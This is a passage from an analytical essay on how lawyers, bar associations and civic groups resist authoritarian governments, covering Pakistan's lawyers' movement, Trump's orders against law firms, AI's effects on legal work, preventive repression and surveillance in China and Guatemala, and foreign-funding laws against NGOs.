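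A bar can also make dangerous cases safer to take. A lawyer who defends a dissident looks like a sympathizer and is easy to punish when acting alone. Under the "cab-rank rule" in England, a barrister must normally accept any case in their field if they are available and the fee is proper, so people can infer little about a barrister's politics from the case. If the police arrest a lawyer anyway, the bar can send colleagues to defend the lawyer.

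Bar associations can help with the coordination problem too. Most people can't tell whether a president may suspend a judge. If lawyers who support rival parties all call a suspension unconstitutional, the public has a good reason to believe them.

Lawyers can refuse to appear in court. Criminal barristers in England and Wales did this in 2022 and won a 15 percent rise in legal aid fees. But much of the harm from a boycott falls on clients, some of whom are in jail awaiting trial, and a ruler who wants his opponents convicted may not mind if their lawyers stay away. A boycott therefore probably gives lawyers little leverage, unless it also stops cases that the government or its business allies need.

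Bar associations can do this work only if they are independent of the government. In 1986 Singapore's Law Society criticized a bill restricting the foreign press, and the government changed the law so that the society could comment on legislation only when asked. In China, officials supervise the lawyers' associations and control licenses. Starting in July 2015, the police detained or questioned about 300 rights lawyers and their associates, and the national association did not defend them.

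### When lawyers fight for political freedom

The sociologists Terence Halliday and Lucien Karpik and the political scientist Malcolm Feeley have studied when lawyers take such risks. Hatcher's *Fighting for Political Freedom* (2009), a review of their 2007 book of the same name, highlights their idea of a *legal complex*, the relations among judges, lawyers, prosecutors and other legally trained people who mobilize over an issue. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Legal Complex in Struggles for Political Liberalism* summarizes the book's opening chapter, which uses sixteen case studies to test whether lawyers do more than respond to the market.

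Halliday, Karpik and Feeley find that lawyers have often fought for limits on the state, independent courts, fair procedure and basic freedoms such as speech and association. Lawyers have been much less dependable allies for people demanding economic equality or even full democracy. They do best when they and judges support each other, since a brave ruling gives lawyers something to rally around and a crowd of lawyers makes the judge harder to remove. They often fail to act when the government controls or divides the bar, or when they share the government's fear of an enemy such as communism.

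Leaders of Chile's bar welcomed the 1973 coup, and the courts mostly deferred to the generals. Over the next decade, lawyers working with the Catholic Church filed more than 5,400 habeas corpus petitions for detained and missing people, and the courts granted about ten.

These findings resemble the earlier evidence that organizations mostly protect themselves. Lawyers need independent courts to do their jobs, just as priests need open churches. But independent courts also help people who aren't lawyers, so a selfish bar may do more for the general public than a selfish union. The legal profession can't be the only route to free government, though, since lawyers seem to have had a smaller part in building it in the Nordic countries, which became some of the freest in the world.

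### Pakistan's lawyers' movement

On March 9, 2007, General Pervez Musharraf, who had ruled Pakistan since a 1999 coup, summoned Chief Justice Iftikhar Chaudhry and told him to resign. Chaudhry had blocked the sale of a state steel company and pressed the intelligence agencies about people who had disappeared. Although he had sworn an oath to Musharraf's government in 2000, he refused to resign, and Musharraf suspended him.

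Lawyers across the country boycotted the courts and marched in their black suits, and new private television channels showed the police beating them. District bar associations invited Chaudhry to speak, which gave the protests set dates and places. In May, crowds along the road from Islamabad to Lahore stretched his drive from the usual four or five hours to about 25. A week later, more than 40 people died in Karachi when armed supporters of a party allied with Musharraf stopped Chaudhry from addressing lawyers there. On July 20 the Supreme Court reinstated him.

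Musharraf responded on November 3 by declaring an emergency, suspending the constitution and demanding a new oath from senior judges. About 60 judges lost their posts, most because they would not swear it. The police arrested thousands of lawyers and other opponents. Musharraf's allies then lost the February 2008 election, and he resigned that August to avoid impeachment.

The new president, Asif Ali Zardari, also delayed bringing Chaudhry back, probably because he feared the judge would revive corruption cases against him. In March 2009 the lawyers began a "long march" on Islamabad. The opposition leader Nawaz Sharif joined them with a huge crowd after the Supreme Court barred him from office. The police in Lahore let the marchers through, and the army chief pressed the government to give way. On March 16, before the march reached the capital, the prime minister announced that Chaudhry would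 return.

Lawyers made up fewer than one in a thousand Pakistanis, and their boycott did little direct damage to Musharraf. Their main contribution was to p. They had a branch in nearly every district and a demand that rival parties could share, and they kept going for two years. The final victory also depended on Sharif's voters, the police and the army.

The restored court used its power assertively. In 2009 it removed about a hundred judges whose appointments it considered unlawful and struck down the amnesty that had protected Zardari. In 2012 it forced out an elected prime minister for contempt. Some lawyers, newly confident, celebrated or committed violence. In 2011 a group of them threw rose petals over the man who had murdered Salman Taseer, a governor who opposed the blasphemy law. In 2019 lawyers stormed a heart hospital in Lahore during a dispute with its doctors, and several patients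 died.

The movement's main achievement has not lasted either. In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new court and gave the army chief lifelong immunity from prosecution. Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest. One of them, Athar Minallah, had been a spokesman for the movement. Bar associations were divided this time, and there were no protests like the marches of 2007.

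### The orders against American law firms

In February 2025 President Trump began punishing law firms with ties to his opponents. He started with security clearances at Covington & Burling, some of whose lawyers had assisted Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted him. On March 6 he signed an executive order against Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes how the order targeted the firm's security clearances, government contracts and access to federal employees and buildings. The order also required government contractors to disclose any business with the firm, which was especially dangerous because a defense company might change lawyers to protect its contracts.

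Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued after Trump issued orders against them. By the end of June 2025, four judges, two of them appointees of George W. Bush, had permanently blocked all four orders. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) found that no president had issued such an order against a prominent law firm before. She held that the order violated, among other things, the firm's right to petition the government and its clients' right to counsel.

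Other firms made deals with Trump. He revoked his order against Paul Weiss after the firm promised $40 million in free legal work. Eight more firms settled although they had received no order, and The Hill concluded that the threat of one was enough. The nine firms promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work.

More is now known about what Trump gained from the deals. In a letter to members of Congress, Kirkland & Ellis (2025) wrote that it remained comfortable with its agreement and could still turn down matters. According to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026), a lawyer for Kirkland has since disclosed almost $12 million in free work for the administration. Elias, in *Big Law sold out to save itself*, adds that this came to more than 6,400 hours for agencies including the Commerce and Defense Departments, and that the firm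 estimated another $18.7 million for outside clients in causes Trump had listed. Elias is not a neutral source, because Trump has targeted him, but the figures are Kirkland's own. The two dollar amounts total about a quarter of the $125 million the firm promised. Scripps News' *Trump unsuccessfully pressured law firms to work for free* (2026) reports that Trump could not get free work from a major firm in defense of his Washington renovation projects.

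The government appealed its four defeats. On March 2, 2026, it told the appeals court that it was dropping the appeals, then reversed itself within a day, and the court let it continue. At the hearing on May 14, its lawyer argued that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, even if he revoked it because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. The court is hearing the firms' cases alongside that of Mark Zaid, a national security lawyer who won a separate ruling over his clearance in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that one observer saw clearances as the government's best chance, and that a ruling was likely within weeks. No ruling seems to have come by early December 2026.

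### Why competitors find it hard to stand together

Law firms face a collective action problem. Suppose an executive order against a firm would cost it $400 million if rivals took its clients, but only $50 million if they didn't. Settling would cost $100 million in free work, so the firm should fight only if it can rely on its rivals to turn its clients away. But each rival gains by taking them. Brad Karp, then the chair of Paul Weiss, told colleagues in March 2025 that other firms had been trying to lure away its clients and lawyers.

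The American Bar Association (ABA) could do little about this. Membership is voluntary, and it can't discipline a firm for poaching a rival's clients or making a deal. It did speak up, and in June 2025 it sued to stop the whole campaign. The suit matters because Howell confirmed that her injunction protected only Perkins Coie, so every other firm had to fight its own case. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but none of the 20 largest by revenue did. Law360's list of filings in the appeal includes a brief from 813 solo lawyers and small firms.

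Neither fighting the orders nor settling ruined the firms' business. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that at least 11 large companies were moving work away from firms that had settled, or giving more to firms that had fought. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) relays the legal journalist David Lat's view that things had not turned out so badly for the firms that settled. It also cites Lat's reporting that big firms are mostly missing from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. If so, the orders achieved part of their purpose even though every judge who ruled on them found them unlawful.

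American lawyers are far richer than Pakistani lawyers and faced much less danger, but their wealth may have been part of the problem. A firm with large corporate clients has a lot to lose, and its partners can leave and take their clients with them if they think its leaders are being reckless. A lawyer in a small Pakistani town had less business to lose and belonged to a bar whose other members were marching too.

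### What AI does to the profession

AI speeds up legal work considerably. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned law students to do realistic tasks with or without AI. One of the tools, OpenAI's o1-preview, raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent, depending on the task. Much better models have come out since.

Hiring of new American lawyers had not collapsed by 2025. About ten months after graduating, 93 percent of the law class of 2024 had jobs, the highest rate on record. That rate is a poor guide to future hiring, because large firms choose many of their recruits a year or two before they graduate. Some of the first job cuts have affected support staff. Clifford Chance, a large London firm, gave AI as one reason for cutting about 50 support jobs in late 2025.

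Junior lawyers are probably the most exposed to AI. Clients have long paid for them to review documents and draft routine contracts, which is also how they learn. If AI takes over that work, firms can save money immediately but run short of experienced lawyers ten years later. The bar would have fewer members paying dues and fewer young people with time to join protest marches. A law license would also be worth less, so the threat of losing it would do less to restrain a government lawyer.

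Regulators have begun to loosen the profession's monopoly. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims courts. Human solicitors remain responsible for the firm's work. A bar association that fights every such service will appear, with some justification, to be protecting its members' fees, and it may lose the public trust it would need in a confrontation with the government.

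### Legal help for people without lawyers

Without AI, many people would get no legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. In 2025 NBC News reported on a tenant in Long Beach, California, who used ChatGPT and another AI tool to fight her eviction. She won her appeal and avoided tens of thousands of dollars in penalties and unpaid rent.

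AI also invents court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps a database of cases in which a court found or strongly implied that someone had relied on such material. By November 2025 it held more than 500 cases and was growing daily. People without lawyers were responsible for about half. The database doesn't show how often AI helps, because nobody records the filings that were fine. Professionals have made errors with AI too. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fake. The next month two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft faulty rulings. These errors should become rarer as models improve and check their citations, so they are a weak reason to expect lawyers to keep their work.

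By making legal work cheaper, AI could help people resist a government. Large firms used to supply many of the hours that a big public interest lawsuit requires. With AI, a small office of determined lawyers might do the same work. Since they would have no corporate clients, the government couldn't frighten them by threatening those clients. This seems to be AI's most valuable contribution here, because it reduces the damage when the biggest firms don't take these cases.

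But more filings help only if judges are willing to rule on them and officials to obey the rulings. AI could have drafted Chile's 5,400 petitions in an afternoon, but the courts would presumably still have rejected them. In Pakistan, the suspended chief justice returned to office because lawyers filled the streets and the police eventually let them pass.

AI could make it easier for a ruler to get around lawyers and judges who refuse to cooperate. If people could argue their cases with AI, the courts could stay open through a lawyers' boycott. Musharraf had to replace the judges who rejected his oath, and some of the people he approached turned him down. If AI drafted the rulings, a few obedient judges might do the work of sixty.

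How much AI would weaken the legal profession's leverage depends partly on where the law still requires a human lawyer. In February 2025 the acting US attorney in Manhattan, Danielle Sassoon, resigned rather than ask a court to drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Several other prosecutors also resigned before the Justice Department found lawyers who would sign the request. AI could have written the request, but a human lawyer would still have had to sign it. Keeping that rule would preserve a little of the profession's leverage, at least until a government persuaded the courts or the legislature to change it.

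## Repression that targets organizations before they act

Governments use *preventive repression* to stop opponents from organizing before they act. Lawyers can usually challenge an arrest or a ban only after it happens, so preventive repression often leaves a court with little to review. If a union never forms, for example, the police have no reason to close its office, and there is no closure to challenge in court.

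Governments have good reason to start with groups. Someone who can bring five hundred others to a march is much more dangerous to a government than one angry citizen, who can do little harm and may win sympathy if punished. In the earlier example (G = 10, L = 30), if the police keep enough groups from forming to cut p, the chance of a joint response, from 0.5 to 0.3, the expected loss drops from 15 to 9. That is less than the gain of 10, so the government benefits from violating the right.

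### What better technology does

Technology can help both governments and their opponents, since a phone that helps people plan a march can also reveal their location to the police. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) built a game-theoretic model of the combined effect. A government chooses r, its effort to stop an opposition group from forming, and the group chooses e, its effort to organize. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own.

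In the simplest version, r is also the probability that the government stops the group, and e is the probability that a group that forms brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − r) × e. Effort reduces the government's payoff by r²/2t and the group's by e²/2t, where t is the level of technology, so with better technology both lose less for the same effort.

The government's best reply to the group is r = t × e, so it represses more when it expects more organizing. The group's best reply to the government is e = t × (1 − r), so it organizes less when it expects more repression. Solving the two equations gives r = t²/(1 + t²) and e = t/(1 + t²).

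| Technology (t) | Chance the group is stopped early | Opposition effort (e) | Chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.24 | 1% |

Early improvements in technology endanger the government, but later ones protect it. The opposition tries equally hard in the first and last rows of the table, but in the last row it almost never gets to act. Better technology gives the government two reasons to repress more: repression is cheaper, and the government expects more organizing. It gives the opposition one reason to organize more and one to organize less.

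Dragu and Lupu find that preventive repression rises even if a new technology helps only the opposition, because the government prepares for the extra organizing. This result doesn't depend on the formulas above, but the turning point does, so the table can't show where a real country stands. The model also leaves out every restraint on the government except expense.

Dragu and Lupu infer that effective constitutional rights would have the same effect as giving the government worse technology. They would make preventive repression harder, so there would be less of it and more open dissent.

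In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022), Dragu and Lupu warn that governments sometimes learn a new tool more slowly than activists but can later put far more resources behind it. A protest movement's early success with an app, or with AI, is therefore weak evidence about who will benefit in the end.

### Less violence without more freedom

Governments tend to commit their worst violence after people have begun to protest. If the police stop protests from starting, they confront fewer crowds, so counts of killings may fall even as people lose the ability to organize. A government could improve its Human Rights Score, which mostly reflects violence and imprisonment, by frightening people out of forming unions.

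Preventive repression also distorts research on repression. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016) used rainfall in African provinces and US states to isolate changes in protest that were unrelated to government policy. Where governments repress preventively, protest had no significant effect on how much they cracked down afterward. A researcher who counted only crackdowns on protests could easily miss how such governments keep control.

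### Arresting the people who connect a network

Suppose a movement has 100 members in ten groups of ten. Everyone knows the others in their own group. One person in each group, the connector, also knows the nine other connectors, so a message can reach all 100 people.

Arresting nine connectors breaks the movement into ten groups that can't reach each other. Nine random arrests would probably catch at most one connector, and would usually leave more than 80 people in contact. Police choosing people at random would need about 83 arrests, on average, to catch nine connectors. Information about who knows whom therefore saves the police more than 70 arrests, and most members may never see an arrest that could anger them.

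The police could use a list of who called whom to find the connectors, the ten people with contacts outside their own group, without knowing what anyone said. Xu (2020) cites simulations by the political scientist David Siegel in which targeted repression prevented mobilization better than random repression at every level of intensity.

The movement can protect itself by giving each group three connectors. The police would then have to arrest 27 people to separate all the groups, but they would also have 30 connectors to find instead of ten. Older organizations are also protected by their procedures for replacing leaders. When the police arrest a branch secretary, the branch can elect a new one whom the other branches will recognize.

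### What Chinese censors removed

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published the best-known evidence that a government can tolerate critics while suppressing organizers. In the first half of 2011 they downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites, many before censors reached them, and later found that censors had deleted about 13 percent. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies often survived. Deletions surged around events that might bring people together offline, and censors then removed posts supporting the government as well as posts attacking it. In a follow-up experiment, published in 2014, they wrote their own posts on 100 sites and found much the same pattern.

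These findings describe China before Xi Jinping tightened control. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, describe stricter censorship and closer control of civil society from late 2012 onward. In 2013 China's highest court said people could go to prison for a defamatory post shared 500 times. Other scholars have questioned whether criticism was ever as safe as the 2011 data suggested. The evidence that censors give special attention to organizing has held up better than the idea that they leave critics alone.

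### Surveillance and targeted arrests

Censors see what people post, but an autocrat also wants to know who would organize a protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), rulers who can't tell determined opponents from mildly unhappy citizens must spend money on everyone, for example through welfare, to keep the mildly unhappy from protesting. With better information, they can arrest the determined opponents and spend less on everyone else.

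Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China began planning in 1998. Its first phase linked databases of residents to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist of petitioners booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

Counties got the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without it. The data cover about 2,860 counties. After the first phase, local spending on police, prosecutors and courts was between 4 and 12 percent higher in counties with the completed system than it would otherwise have been. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly there. This shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so security costs alone can't explain it.

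A second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. These counties then averaged roughly 0.1 more political prisoners per year; the average across all counties was 0.13. That is only about 60 extra recorded prisoners a year among hundreds of millions of residents. The records surely miss many people, but such a small number is consistent with surveillance letting police pick out a few organizers.

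By 2017 the difference in political prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation. The spending figures also call for caution, and are less direct evidence than the prisoner data. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) shows in a formal model that higher security spending can accompany a weaker ability to repress if the security services are corrupt.

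Xu's results support Drago and Laine's suspicion that surveillance would make autocrats less generous, and the state Xu studied still needed its people's work.

### Facial recognition and later protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence on AI. It matches 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more of it in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), later purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

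It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by estimating when local weather, which affects whether people gather, made unrest more likely. They then checked whether that weather had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in the police's stock of AI contracts reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, or by about half when police had bought cameras alongside the AI. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools.

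This is good evidence that AI can prevent some protests, though the main estimate is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. The police also didn't receive AI at random, so something else about those places could explain the result. A protest that depends on the weather may be easier to prevent than one called by a large union. Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

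A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of them worked at desks. A smaller patrol force would have fewer officers who could refuse an order.

### Guatemala's police archive

Surveillance in Guatemala between 1975 and 1985 depended on informers and paper files. Using confidential police records from those years, Sullivan (2016) found in *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* that dissent fell significantly when the government attacked the hidden work of building an organization, such as holding meetings, training people and raising money. Dissent grew when the government attacked protests already under way.

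The government presumably chose its targets partly by how dangerous they looked, which could produce a misleading pattern. To check for this, Sullivan used changes in repression linked to reports by human rights groups, since the government adjusted its methods when outsiders were watching. The results were in the same direction, but the check has serious weaknesses. Human rights groups may have had more trouble documenting abuses where repression was worst, and their reports didn't record which kind of activity the government had attacked.

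The Guatemalan case also shows that preventive repression can be extremely violent. An army officer told an interviewer that the government might pay off a squatters' movement because foreign lenders were watching human rights. Twelve of the movement's leaders were later found dead in garbage bags at the city dump, with signs of torture. Better surveillance may therefore reduce the number of people a government attacks without reducing the violence it uses against those it identifies.

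Guatemala's government attacked organizing more often in populous, literate municipalities, where the state was probably more capable. AI could give other governments some of that capability without informers in every neighborhood.

### Language models that monitor groups

Most of the public evidence that governments want to use language models to read citizens' posts and messages concerns China. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a tool that monitored social media for calls to protest. The users claimed that the tool sent its findings to Chinese authorities. OpenAI thought the tool ran on other models, including one from Meta that anyone could download, so the ban could not have shut it down.

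In October 2025 OpenAI reported that users with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked for help planning surveillance. One wanted a proposal for a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had run such a system. In February 2026 it described an account, apparently used by someone in Chinese law enforcement, that had used its AI to edit reports on a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. The campaign employed hundreds of people, according to these reports, and the AI helped with their paperwork rather than replacing them.

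Independent researchers have found signs of more direct use. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked set of 133,000 Chinese texts meant to help a language model flag sensitive posts. High-priority topics included pollution, financial fraud and labor disputes, all of which can lead to protests. That December the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which is partly funded by the Australian government, reported that Chinese institutions were building models to follow public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. With such models, the police would not have to find enough loyal speakers of these languages.

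Democracies use AI for political monitoring too. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. In September a federal judge found that the government's broader effort to deport pro-Palestinian noncitizens had violated their freedom of speech. But the court record would not include a student who had already decided not to join a campus group.

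AI companies can report only what they notice on their own services, and they choose what to publish. Their reports show that some officials want to use AI to monitor groups, and that a few have tried to build tools to do it. The reports can't show how common such monitoring is or whether it has stopped anyone from organizing.

### People who hide their views

A government that frightens people has trouble learning what they think. Dragu and Lupu give the example of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, who held a referendum in 1988 on extending his rule, expecting to win, but lost. After 15 years of repression, he had few ways to tell real supporters from people who were afraid.

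AI probably weakens the protection people get from hiding their opinions, without removing it. Software can examine whom people call, where they go and what they write to friends, as well as what they tell the police. But it will reveal little about opinions people never express, and a model trained on public praise of the ruler may classify frightened people as loyal.

Organizers are also rare, which makes them hard to find even with accurate software. Suppose a city of 10 million has 1,000 secret organizers, and software recognizes 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The software's list would contain 990 organizers and about 100,000 other people. Human officers could not investigate everyone on it, and arresting them all would make many new enemies.

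AI agents could read all 100,000 people's messages as a second check. If this check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 980 organizers and 1,000 others would remain. But both checks would use much of the same data, so they would share some mistakes. Still, the shortage of people to read the files has been one of the main limits on mass surveillance, and AI seems likely to remove most of that limit.

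### Security agencies with their own interests

Rulers depend on specialized agencies for preventive repression, and those agencies can exploit their position for their own gain. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) model an agency that can use its political influence to take a larger share of the benefits of power from the ruler, or make money through corruption. The ruler is more likely to survive when political influence is the agency's only option, because its gains then depend on keeping him in office. Corruption diverts the agency's effort from repression. An officer who takes bribes from a banned group also has a reason to leave the group out of his reports.

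AI could help a ruler check such reports against bank records and phone data. It could also combine files that rival agencies keep in incompatible formats. But rulers often keep their agencies separate so that none becomes strong enough to stage a coup. A single system that searched every agency's files would give great power to whoever ran it, so a cautious ruler might accept worse information instead.

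### Backlash and adaptation

In Guatemala, repression backfired when it targeted protests already under way. AI may help governments avoid this mistake by acting sooner and less visibly. It could also remove a reason to tolerate opposition. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, argue that rulers who can fully repress political action do so, while those with more moderate capacity may allow open competition. A government that tolerates an opposition party because it can't suppress all dissent might stop tolerating it once AI makes full suppression possible.

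People also seem to object less to cameras than to informers. In a talk summarized in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that both kinds of surveillance deter political participation, but that digital surveillance can spread quickly with little resistance because it is less intrusive. The deterrent may wear off, though. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that digital surveillance makes Chinese citizens more obedient in everyday matters until they get used to it and revise their view of the risks.

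People can also protest without an organization for the police to break up. In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in the Chinese city of Urumqi, crowds in several cities demonstrated against COVID-19 restrictions, many holding blank sheets of paper. They had no central leadership for the police to arrest in advance. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though the protests were only one of its reasons. The police traced some participants through their phones, and no lasting organization emerged that could press for more.

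Groups that want to last can leave their phones at home, meet in person and tell members only what they need to know. These habits make a group harder to watch but also harder to join. Large groups find secrecy especially difficult. A congregation of thirty can meet in someone's living room, as Russia's Jehovah's Witnesses did after the ban. But a union can't call a strike without telling its members, and if it has 30,000 of them, at least one is probably a police informant.

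## Who pays for independent organizations

Even a group that the police leave alone has to pay rent, salaries and legal fees. Its autonomy depends heavily on where this money comes from, because anyone who can cut off the money has some power over what the group does. AI could shrink the wages from which members pay dues. It could also make a few people and companies rich enough to fund almost any group they liked.

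### Who can stop the money

Dues come from the people a group exists to serve, so leaders who ignore their members lose income. But dues often pass through an employer's payroll, and a government can interfere with the deductions, as Tunisia's did with the UGTT. If a group relies on small gifts from thousands of people, no single donor can cut off its funding, though a bank or payment company can refuse to process the gifts. A foundation's board can change its priorities at a single meeting. The government that sends foreign aid can end it, and the recipient country's government can block it. State grants make a group dependent on a government it may later have to oppose.

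Unions and congregations get much of their money from members. Human rights groups and other nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) in poorer countries often rely on foreign donors. Chilton and Versteeg point out that constitutions directly recognize trade unions, parties and religious groups, which gives those groups a stronger legal basis than NGOs have for objecting when a government restricts their core activities.

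### If members' wages fell by a third

Suppose a union has 10,000 members who each earn $3,000 a month and pay 1 percent of it in dues. The union collects $3.6 million a year, spends $2.4 million on staff and offices, and puts the remaining $1.2 million into its strike fund. This hypothetical example is not evidence that wages will fall.

| Situation | Members | Monthly wage | Yearly dues at 1% | Shortfall | Rate needed to fill it |
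|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | $3,000 | $3.6 million | none | 1% |
| Wages fall by a third | 10,000 | $2,000 | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | 1.5% |
| A fifth of members also leave | 8,000 | $2,000 | $1.92 million | $1.68 million | about 1.9% |

In the second row, the union can still pay its staff but can no longer add to its strike fund. It would look healthy from outside, with the same offices and membership numbers. In the third row, it can't cover its basic costs. To cover them, each remaining member would have to pay $37.50 a month instead of $30, out of a much smaller wage, and some would presumably leave instead.

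A foundation could cover the $1.68 million, but it would then supply almost half the budget. If the foundation later withdrew, a reserve of $1 million would pay for the staff and offices for about two years, but only if the union stopped paying into its strike fund. Gifts of $50 a year would be safer, but the union would need 33,600 donors, more than four for every member it had left. An advocacy group that relies on gifts could be hit harder, because people who lose a third of their income may cut donations before they cut union dues.

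The gap might be smaller than estimated here. If wages fell everywhere, the union's staff would cost less, and AI could do some of their work.

### Laws that cut off funding

A *foreign-agent law* requires groups that receive foreign money to register under a label that suggests they work for another country. Russia adopted the best-known version in 2012. In December 2021 its Supreme Court ordered Memorial, which documented Soviet repression, to close, partly for failing to put the label on its publications. Voters have a legitimate interest in knowing who pays for political campaigns, and defenders of such laws often cite the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The American law mainly covers people who act at a foreign principal's request or direction, while the Russian one could cover a group simply because it had a foreign grant and did something political.

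Other laws limit funding directly. Under a law Ethiopia passed in 2009, groups that got more than 10 percent of their income from abroad could not work on human rights. They also could not spend more than 30 percent of their budget on "administrative costs", which could include a rights group's legal aid and advocacy. India has restricted foreign donations since 1976, and since 2020 it has required them all to arrive through a single bank branch in New Delhi. Governments can also freeze accounts, remove tax exemptions or shut groups down. Nicaragua closed 1,500 organizations on one day in August 2024.

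In Ethiopia the damage came quickly. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2015) found in *Who Survived?* that most local human rights groups disappeared, and that the survivors either rebranded or moved to permitted work. Most "briefcase NGOs", sham organizations set up to attract foreign grants, disappeared too. So the government's complaint about foreign money was partly true, which is one reason such laws can be popular. Ethiopia replaced the law in 2019, but a new law alone can't revive a group that has lost its staff and its members' trust.

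### When governments adopt these laws

Between 1993 and 2012, 39 of the world's 153 low- and middle-income countries restricted foreign funding for NGOs. Some banned it outright for local groups, while others limited who could receive it and for what purpose, according to OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?* In *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), Dupuy, Ron and Prakash studied what preceded these laws. An increase of one log unit in foreign aid (about 2.7 times as much aid, if the logarithm is natural) raised the probability of a new restriction by 6.7 percent. The same increase combined with a competitive election raised it by 11 percent. They argue that governments see aid to NGOs as help for their opponents, and restrict it after a close election frightens them.

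Governments seem to use laws to prevent opposition and violence to respond to protests. From 1990 to 2013, closer elections were associated with more legal restrictions on NGOs, while protests were associated with more violence against activists. A law takes months to pass, so it is of little use against a crowd already in the street. But it is convenient for preventive repression because it looks like ordinary regulation and doesn't require soldiers to shoot anyone.

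Over the same years, countries that depended more on aid were less likely to restrict foreign funding. This seems to conflict with the finding that more aid makes restrictions more likely. Both could be true if aid gives a government a reason to fear NGOs and a reason not to offend donors. Kyrgyzstan's parliament rejected a foreign-agent bill in 2016, after legislators said the country needed the money, but passed a similar law in 2024.

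Donors don't seem to punish governments much for these laws. Right, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *Pushing Back or Backing Down?*, followed aid from 19 donor countries to 110 recipients between 2005 and 2019. They separated donors that spend a large share of their aid on democracy, such as Sweden at nearly 25 percent, from donors like France that spend very little on it. One of their methods compares each donor-recipient pair with similar pairs in which the recipient passed no new law.

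After a restrictive law, the democracy-minded donors cut their democracy aid to the country by 70 percent, or about $3.3 million a year for an average donor-recipient pair. The cut lasted through the end of the data. The other donors changed nothing, and economic aid fell little if at all. Some of the effect may be a response to wider repression, since a government that attacks NGOs is often doing other things donors dislike. Still, governments have a clear incentive to pass such laws, because their critics lose funding through both the law and the donors' cuts, while the money for roads and clinics keeps coming. Donors could add to L, the loss a government suffers for violating rights in the earlier inequality, but mostly they haven't.

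### Georgia since 2024

Georgia has used almost all of these tools within two years. A 2024 law made NGOs and media with more than 20 percent foreign funding register as "serving the interests of a foreign power" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Most foreign-funded groups refused, so in April 2025 parliament passed a harsher foreign-agents act with prison terms of up to five years, and made foreign donors get the government's approval for each grant. Since March 2026, anyone who takes a foreign grant without approval can be sentenced to six years in prison.

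The authorities also froze the accounts of 12 groups in 2025, in an investigation into alleged sabotage during protests. One of these groups had enough money to operate until the end of 2026 but could not use it. A judge justified one freeze by citing the group's purchase of 30 gas masks, protective goggles and several flags. Of 114 community organizations active in 2024, only 37 were still operating in 2025. The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association suspended its free legal aid.

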